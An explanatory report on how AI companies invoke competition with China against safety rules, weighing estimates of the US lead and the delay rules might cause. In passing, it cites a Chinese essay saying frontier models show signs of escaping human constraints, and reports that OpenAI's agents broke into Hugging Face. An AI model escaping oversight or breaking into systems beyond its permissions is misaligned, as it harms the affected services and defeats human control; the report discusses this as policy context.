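# How AI companies use international competition to argue against safety rules

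## What the argument is and how it entered AI policy

Since 2023, lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have proposed rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most of the rules would require a company to check its product for dangers before selling it, write down its precautions, or answer for serious harm. AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have objected that many of these rules would slow developers at home and benefit a rival country, usually China. This objection, the race argument, is the claim that lawmakers should weaken, delay or drop a safety or oversight rule because it would help a rival country in AI.

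### One sentence, taken apart

A good example is the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a threshold of computing power, and it would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling critical harm. That care included pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.

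Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in nearly 100 AI companies, put up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, published at the time in the newsletter Transformer, quotes the site's warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development".

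The sentence names a rule (SB 1047) and a rival that would gain from it (China), and the form letter added the request to stop the bill. The word "let" only implies that the bill would slow American developers. A California bill can give China the lead only if compliance takes enough time, money or people away from those developers. Whether it does depends on the regulatory delay, which is the time a rule adds before a developer can release a model or start work on the next one. It also depends on the lead, which is how many months one country's best models are ahead of another's. A three-week delay matters little to a country that is a year ahead but a great deal to one that is a month ahead, and it matters more if it recurs with every new model. The slogan includes no figure for the delay or the lead.

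In a letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", citing a New York Times article from the week before. The firm argued that this made it the worst time to put "unproven and arbitrary burdens" on the field. The argument is reasonable, because if the lead is small, the country can tolerate less delay, and a burden that would have been acceptable two years earlier may no longer be. But it still needs an estimate of how much delay the burden would cause.

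### Objections that do not need a rival

The race argument usually appears alongside other objections. Fortune (2024) listed what opponents held against SB 1047: vague language, fear of liability for what customers do with a model, harm to startups and open-source developers, more power for a few rich companies, and, finally, China taking the lead. An objection belongs to "the China argument" only if it would fail without a foreign rival.

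The complaint that regulation harms innovation at home is separate from the argument about international competition, though the two are easily confused. Andreessen Horowitz objected that developers would have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, that startups would need expensive outside lawyers to do so, and that large companies with legal departments would benefit. These objections would apply even if no other country were developing AI. The firm and the startup accelerator Y Combinator also made a charge that didn't involve China. According to the newsletter Transformer, they portrayed the bill as a ploy by market leaders to keep competitors out. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Transformer responded that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill and that both investors owned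 stakes in OpenAI, the market leader.

When companies threaten to leave a jurisdiction, the rival that would gain is usually another state, not a foreign country. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would flee California, take their tax revenue with them and leave other states to fill the void. That is a real worry for a California legislator, but a laboratory that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American. Andreessen Horowitz combined interstate and international competition when it wrote of losing developers to "other states and countries", including China. The relocations it had just cited, by Apple, HP and Tesla, were moves or expansions to places like Texas and North Carolina, and its next example was Apple and Meta's decision to withhold AI models from the European Union. Preemption, the displacement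 of state law by federal law, would remove the reason to move between states, but it would do nothing about competition with China unless the federal rule were also lighter.

Another objection is that a rule is badly drafted. In August 2024, after the California Assembly had amended SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the changes had added flexibility and clarity but that "substantial problems with the underlying construct" remained. Someone who makes this objection concedes that a better bill might deserve to pass. Amendments can in principle resolve it, but they answer the race argument only if they shorten the delay, since even a well-drafted rule may take three months to satisfy.

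Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, nonetheless observes that opponents of California's SB 1047 widely used ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and that appeals to national security seem especially powerful at the national level. Counting all the opposition to the bill as race argument would overstate how much of it was about China.

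### Granting the danger and putting it second

People can invoke China to argue against safety rules without believing that AI is safe. Some do believe it is safe, but some of the argument's most prominent users have said that it is not.

In spring 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause, saying "it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview, he called the concerns about AI legitimate and said they might even be understated, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop ‘Guardrails’ For AI* (2023).

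That position is coherent. Let H stand for the harm a rule would prevent, p for the added chance that the rival takes the lead because of the rule, and L for how bad that outcome would be. The race argument is that p × L is greater than H. A speaker can think H is large and still oppose the rule, provided L is larger and p is not tiny. A speaker who thinks H is zero can oppose the rule without mentioning China. More evidence that AI is dangerous therefore does not defeat the race argument by itself, because the person making it may already accept the danger. A person who sincerely reasons this way should also not object to rules that cause almost no delay, since p is close to zero for those rules.

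The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, reasoned this way about autonomous weapons. In *Chapter 4* of its 2021 final report, the commissioners accepted that unchecked global use of such weapons could cause unintended escalation, but they declined to support a global ban. They argued that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*), so a treaty would bind only the United States and its allies. They did propose other precautions: a public pledge that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, talks with Beijing about crisis stability, and research into ways of verifying future agreements.

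### From China's 2017 plan to ChatGPT

American talk of an AI race with China took off after July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council presented AI as a new focus of international competition, so the idea of a rivalry did not come only from Washington. But it also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and top talent, and it made regulation part of the programme, with the beginnings of AI laws, ethical norms and a capacity for security assessment due by 2025.

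American companies soon began to cite the rivalry in arguments about regulation. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million of the site's users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the transcript published by Congress, Zuckerberg named three principles: plain explanations of how a company uses data, control for users, and room for innovation. He used face recognition as an example of the third, saying in a single sentence that companies should obtain special consent for it but that Americans had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

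The notes Zuckerberg had brought were blunter. A press photographer photographed them, and Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* printed the line prepared for a question about splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". One remark was about privacy and the other about antitrust, the law against monopolies, rather than AI safety in the present sense. But the argument already had its current form, and only the rule it opposes has changed since.

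For the next four years the argument stayed mostly in those two fields. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has collected the cases. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations funded by or linked to Big Tech. In 2022 an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race with China" to argue against a federal privacy bill.

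Not everyone in government accepted this. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, President Biden rejected the idea that the answer to foreign monopolies was to tolerate domestic ones. Meanwhile, China was acting against its own giants, including Alibaba and Tencent, and developing data protection laws. This weakened the claim that China had no rules, though AI Now notes that Chinese laws on paper do not guarantee enforcement.

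The NSCAI gave the idea of an AI race official standing. Its 2021 report opened with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work told Congress and the president that "we must win the AI competition" and that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They mostly wanted government action, including $40 billion for research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, a new academy for digital talent, and a White House council on technology. The letter contains no request to drop a safety rule, and it calls on democracies to build standards that protect privacy. The commission also wanted tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The Biden administration imposed sweeping ones in October 2022. People who had worked at or around the commission helped bring them about,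 according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Someone can believe there is an AI race without accepting the race argument. In 2022, that belief was used to justify a severe restriction on what American chip companies could sell, and it was later used to oppose rules on American developers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the export controls. Proposals to regulate AI models themselves soon followed, and opponents used the argument against them. Schmidt used it against the proposed pause in April 2023. That year Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between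 countries and that several senators took up the theme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bipartisan consensus that rules must not hamper the contest with China, although Democrats tended to add that well-designed guardrails could help innovation. It also finds a similar dynamic in Beijing. By then companies were using the argument to support requests ranging from looser copyright law to faster data center construction.

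### Strategy, sincerity and truth

Critics often call this a lobbying strategy, with good reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens the industry's lobbying to earlier episodes in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications, recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy around Soviet advantages that turned out not to exist. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the race narrative began as a fiction and notes that many of its promoters stand to profit from it.

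Whether someone gains from a claim, whether they believe it and whether it is true are separate questions, and evidence on one is not yet evidence on the others. Andreessen Horowitz would benefit from lighter rules whether or not Chinese models were catching up, so its statements are weak evidence on the matter. A sensible legislator would look at the models instead, and they may be catching up. The missile gap was false because the Soviet Union had few missiles, and it would have been just as false if claimed by someone with no shares in a defense company. Interests exist on the other side too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

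It is harder to establish that advocates believe the argument than that they have an interest in making it. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates are true believers, and He and Heeks report that some of the critical literature also finds genuine belief. The same person may well be motivated by both belief and self-interest.

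Zuckerberg's case shows how little even private documents can settle. In 2018, the same year his Senate notes predicted that a breakup would strengthen the Chinese, he wrote in an email that "most companies actually perform better after they've been split up". Both claims could be true despite the apparent conflict, since a spun-off Instagram could do well for its shareholders while American companies as a group lost ground abroad. *Resurfaced email reveals Mark Zuckerberg considered selling Instagram six years ago* (Witte, 2025) reports that when a government lawyer at Meta's antitrust trial asked which episode in corporate history the email referred to, Zuckerberg answered, "I'm not sure what I had in mind then."

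## How large the lead is, and how much of it a safety rule could cost

The race argument consists of claims about the world, and people can check those without settling what Zuckerberg or anyone else had in mind. To count against a particular rule, it needs four premises:

1. The country has a lead worth keeping.
2. The rule would cost a meaningful part of that lead.
3. The rival would not accept similar limits.
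4. Being first without the rule is safer than being later with it.

The argument fails unless all four premises are true. If a rule would shorten an eight-month lead by three days, the rival's ruthlessness hardly matters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, similarly divides the argument into the assumptions that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country more secure on balance. Abiri has no separate premise about the rival's conduct, but there should be one, because a rule that both countries adopted would delay both and leave the lead roughly unchanged.

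By 2026 several groups had measured the size of the lead with some care, but far fewer had tried to measure how much a safety rule could reduce it.

### Eight months, five months or a couple of weeks

On June 8, 2026, David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advised President Trump, warned that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) estimated a similar gap, finding V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

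CAISI took its method from educational testing, where examiners use the same answers to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions were. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looked up when American models had first reached V4 Pro's ability. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro came out.

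Estimates of the lead depend a good deal on the choice of benchmarks. On the ones DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months old, but DeepSeek's own technical paper put it three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap deserves more weight than the two months suggested by DeepSeek's published benchmarks. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model to pass those two.

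Over the summer the gap narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Overall it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months by release date. In hacking ability it matched an American model from February, only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability separately. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, against six to ten months for comparable models through most of 2025. (Open-weight models, like these two, are ones whose parameters anyone can download and run.)

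On July 16, another Beijing company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages). Both American models were less than six weeks old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which included his remark, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in its headline.

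Broader tests did not support this. In May, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A week after K3's launch, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. The institutes ran only quick tests of a single skill and did not estimate the lead in months, but two equally capable models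 would not produce such different results.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, measures the lead in months and distinguishes two gaps that most commentators treat as one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. K3's backward-looking gap was only about a month and a half on a popular index that leans toward everyday office and coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each test is. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need a little under nine months to match Mythos Preview, counting from Anthropic's announcement of that model in April. Trend lines for the US and China as a whole gave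 eleven months. The forward-looking gap is closer to what the race argument is about, since the worry is when China will have today's American abilities, but it is a forecast with wide uncertainty.

K3 looks less like a break from the trend when set against the longer record. Epoch AI, the research group behind that index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. By November, estimates were back in the usual range, and Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The same month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

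Other sources give the gap in percent, and their figures are much more alarming. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. None of these figures can be converted into months, because a percentage depends on how hard the test is, and on an easy test all the models score near the top. In CAISI's April results, V4 Pro was six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public set of science questions and 34 points behind it on a private programming test.

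The United States does have a lead, as the argument against safety rules assumes. For late 2026, a reasonable working estimate of that lead is eight months, and a reasonable pessimistic estimate is five.

### Whether a short lead is worth much

Abiri argues that the American lead is real but temporary. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to how easily AI know-how spreads. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in under two years. Developers publish many of their models, and researchers take their methods with them when they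 change jobs. Chinese companies that were short of chips learned to get more out of the ones they had. On this view, a country that drops its safeguards to move faster takes on permanent risks for a benefit that won't last.

Abiri's evidence shows that know-how spreads and that a head start from any single model is short-lived, but that is not enough to support his conclusion. Some of the evidence also relies on percentage scores, which can hide differences between models near the top of the scale. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, probably in large part because strong models were already answering most questions correctly. More importantly, each American advance spread within months, but American companies kept making new ones. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The race argument can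 therefore rest on a lead that companies keep renewing, provided nothing stops them.

Abiri also concedes that trading safeguards for a year of superiority might be rational if that year brought decisive benefits, such as the chance to secure critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defense. Defenders of the race argument can go further and say that a short lead makes each month more valuable. Andreessen Horowitz argued along these lines against SB 1047 in 2024, and Sacks did so after Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he complained about bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

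The reply is right if what matters is who first reaches some dangerous or decisive ability. But it depends on the assumption that getting there a few months earlier is worth something. The size of the lead cannot establish that assumption, which belongs to the fourth premise.

Both supporters and opponents of safety rules have used the lead to support positions they already held, whatever they thought its size was. In 2023 the newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued that the American lead was large enough for the country to adopt guardrails, even ones that stifled innovation. Abiri argues that the lead is too brief to justify giving up guardrails. Sacks opposed new rules when he thought the lead was six to nine months, and still opposed them a month later when he thought it was nearly gone.

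### The cost in money

The most explicit estimate of what safety rules cost comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, a blogger who sides with the AI safety movement. Alexander looked at the most discussed safety bills of 2025, chiefly SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. The bills would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test their models for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

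Alexander estimated the cost of the testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such work. He guessed that their yearly budgets were $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company because it pays higher salaries. He expected the training of GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and chips that report their location.

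Alexander then converted the cost into computing power. If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, then after a 2% increase in costs it can train one about 9.8 times as large. He did not convert this into days, but as a rule of thumb he counts a tenfold advantage in computing power as one to two years of lead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, falling from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander acknowledges that he may be off by a factor of ten. A 10% increase in costs would shorten the lead by two weeks to a month.

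He thinks the effect is so small that even its direction is uncertain, because the same rules could also lengthen the lead. Security requirements that stop a dangerous model from escaping would also keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. American precautions might strengthen the position of people in China who want precautions there. A modest rule that prevents an accident may also prevent the much harsher rules that would follow one.

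Nearly every number in this estimate is a guess, and Alexander presents them as guesses. A larger weakness is that the estimate measures the burden of the rules in dollars rather than time. A company with $50 billion to spend on training can easily absorb a $25 million expense, but it can't recover a month lost to waiting. The estimate also covers only rules about testing and disclosure. Alexander says that a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires yearly impact assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions, could do far more damage. It would slow the adoption of AI, where he expects China to compete hardest.

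Opponents of regulation have said more about the direction of its effect than about the size. Sacks gave no estimate in months or dollars when he issued his warning after Kimi K3. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Abiri cites for the other side, argued in 2021 that the European Union's AI Act would add overhead to all AI spending, including fixed costs for compliance staff and formal assessments. This is a serious concern for small companies, but a weaker argument against rules like SB 53, which apply only to the very largest developers.

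Abiri goes further than Alexander and argues that good rules can speed companies up. He rejects the view that rules are a heavy drag, which he confusingly calls the "low drag assumption". IBM reports that shared standards for documenting data cut the time it needs to clear outside data by 58%. Financial firms that tested products under a British regulator's supervision won approval 40% faster than firms on the ordinary route. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator fixed deadlines and more resources.

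These examples compare good regulation with clumsy regulation, while the race argument compares regulation with none. On that second comparison, the drug figures weaken Abiri's argument, because a 9.9-month review may be well run but is still longer than the whole American lead in AI.

### The cost in time

The best argument against safety rules is therefore that they delay releases, and some evidence supports it. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that in 2026 American officials delayed the public release of the newest models for several weeks because they feared hackers would get hold of them. Chinese regulators took about six months to approve Baidu's chatbot Ernie in 2023, though they approved later models within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Some delay would occur without any rule, because American labs test their models for safety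 more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, and scaling01 guesses that this difference could account for another month of the true gap. A law that requires pre-release testing a company already does adds only paperwork.

A simple formula shows which kinds of delay matter:

Lead left = L − nd − sT

Here L is the lead in months (in the previous section, L was the harm of losing the lead), d is the delay from one review, and n is the number of reviews that shorten the lead. The variable s is the share of development speed that a company loses to compliance, and T is the number of months that have passed.

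The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses s = 0.01, in line with Alexander's 1%, and T = 24 months, and it counts 30 days as one month. Reviews of 30 and 90 days both came up in US policy in 2026.

| Reviews that push back the lead | Months left from a lead of 8 | Months left from a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| One of 30 days | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| One of 90 days | 4.8 | 1.8 |
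| Four of 30 days | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Four of 90 days | −4.2 | −7.2 |

The steady 1% burden adds up to about a week over two years, so Alexander is right that a burden of that size can't decide a race. The reviews can decide one, because a single 90-day delay takes more than a third of an eight-month lead, and the third such delay puts the rival ahead. With a five-month lead, even four 30-day reviews use up all but about a month. A rule's opponents can reach these numbers without exaggerating if they can show that each review holds up the next model.

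Often it would not, because while examiners look at a finished model, the company can keep training its successor and its engineers can use the finished model at work. Then n is zero, even if every model waits 90 days for release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model to the public, and the wait did not require them to stop work.

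Waiting to release a model still hurts the company, because it earns nothing from the model and learns nothing from users in the meantime. A startup that needs the income may have to delay its next training run. The wait also makes the lead look smaller than it is, since CAISI and Epoch AI mostly compare models that companies have released. Scaling01 suspects this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back stronger models because they were unsure of the law on releasing them. If so, Kimi K3 caused a shock partly because people were comparing China's newest model with American models that were not the newest.

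A rule could also forbid a company to begin training a new model before the government has cleared the last one, or to use an uncleared model for research. Reviews would then happen one after another, and the bottom row of the table would be a reasonable guide to the result. Sacks complained about approval of releases, but his complaint would be much stronger against a rule on training or internal use. Legislators who want to avoid this problem can limit the approval requirement to releases.

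The formula probably overstates the loss in one respect, because it assumes that Chinese developers move at the same speed whatever American companies do. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling its models through millions of exchanges, and Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has made a similar charge against Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this helps. To the extent that it does, delaying a model's release by three months also delays rivals' copying of it, so the lead shrinks by less than three months.

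### Chips, power and stolen models

If the goal is to protect the US lead over China, everything else that affects the lead matters too, not just safety rules, and chips have the largest effect. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add about ten times as much, and if the government also let Nvidia sell better chips directly to China, about twice as much.

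By the same rule of thumb that put the effect of safety rules at three to six days, the American lead would shrink by eight to seventeen months if the US went from having ten times China's computing power to having twice as much. That is probably an overestimate, because Wang puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly seven times, and the measured lead is well short of the year or more that the rule of thumb implies. The figures from the Institute for Progress also describe new chips, so the effect would take time to build. But an error in the rule of thumb would change both estimates by the same proportion, so the comparison would still hold. On these assumptions, the change in chip supply shortens the lead about eighty times as much as a 2% increase in training costs. Some of the people who warn most loudly that safety rules will help China, including Sacks, have also worked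 to loosen controls on chip sales.

Alexander's comparison is fair for the bills he considered, but it would not justify a badly designed approval system. Four 90-day delays in a row would add up to about a year, which is in the same range as the lead lost through the chip sales.

Electricity also limits computing power, because chips can't run without it. Sacks listed both bans on new data centers and release approvals among America's mistakes. The bans may well be the more serious mistake, because they limit how much computing power the country can use, while a release review leaves the data centers running.

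A frontier model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied the weights of the best unreleased American model would immediately close the gap for that generation. In 2023, intruders stole details of OpenAI's internal work. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff. Reporting does not stop a thief, but if it leads one company to fix a weakness that a thief would have used, the rule will have saved months of the lead while using up days of it.

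## Whether the rival would hold back, and whether being first is safer

People who make the race argument usually assume that the rival would not accept limits. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears that America must slow down before someone builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. He also noticed that many people defend American strategy this way right after admitting that they are not experts on China.

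The third of the race argument's four premises is that China won't slow down. The fourth is that arriving first without a rule is safer than arriving later with it, and that premise would need a defense even if the third were certain.

### What Chinese developers already have to do

China regulates public chatbots more tightly than the US federal government does. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which covers nearly any popular chatbot. Baidu had to wait six months to release its chatbot Ernie, which shows how long such a check can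 take.

Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab can therefore train its next model and use it for research while the regulator is still reviewing the last one, so this kind of delay sets a country back the least.

The rules also have a different purpose from the American bills. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC first built its filing system for recommendation algorithms, to keep control of what people read and watch, and later adapted it for generative AI. Passing such a check is little evidence that a model can't help someone attack a power grid. This difference in purpose matters a great deal for the risk of an accident but hardly affects the third premise, because waiting three months for a censor delays a company as much as waiting three months for a safety tester.

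China still has no national AI law. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the State Council had been working on one since mid-2023. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the government then put it off. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, promised to speed up a comprehensive law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). Those standards could cover training, which the 2023 measures mostly do not. But Wang published no draft, and the justice minister had already promised in the spring to speed up research on AI legislation.

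Two weeks later, 青原 (2026) gave a much starker warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi. 青原 writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. 青原 wants safety red lines and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

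青原 does not offer a Chinese slowdown. 青原 also asks for room for industry to experiment, rejects any single regulatory template, and blames unilateral export controls for destroying trust. Under 青原's proposal, international cooperation should begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, so limits on frontier models would presumably come late.

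### The race argument in Beijing

Competition with the United States has been a reason for lenient rules in China too. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Scholars held roundtables and proposed softer wording, and Baidu quietly lobbied for much the same changes. The version published in July adopted many of these changes.

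The Carnegie Endowment attributes the retreat to foreign competition and a weak economy. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, just as American export controls threatened their supply of chips. The economy was also in its worst state for decades, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023. The weak economy might have been enough on its own to cause the retreat. But the scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the new rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which resembles the argument American lobbyists make.

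Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, expressed the same thinking on December 2, 2026, when he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao was responding to American calls for a slowdown, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, and wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Qiushi's website had published a milder version in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in a commentary on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026) faulted Europe for rules so strict that they hurt innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety, and said China should develop AI and govern it at the same time.

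The Carnegie Endowment finds that since 2017 China's leadership has loosened its rules when it felt technologically weak and tightened them when it felt strong. If this pattern holds, a larger American lead makes Chinese restraint less likely. American officials who try to widen the lead and then cite China's lack of restraint as a reason not to regulate would be partly responsible for that lack of restraint. However, two or three shifts in eight years are weak evidence for a general rule, and the economy rose and fell with the leadership's confidence for most of that time, so their effects are hard to separate.

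China's official response to American talk of slowing down has been hostile. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slower pace, the Foreign Ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and the nationalist Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) point out in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation so that American labs could keep their lead. The official replies were mostly about those requests, so they are poor evidence of how the Chinese government would answer a proposal that bound both countries equally.

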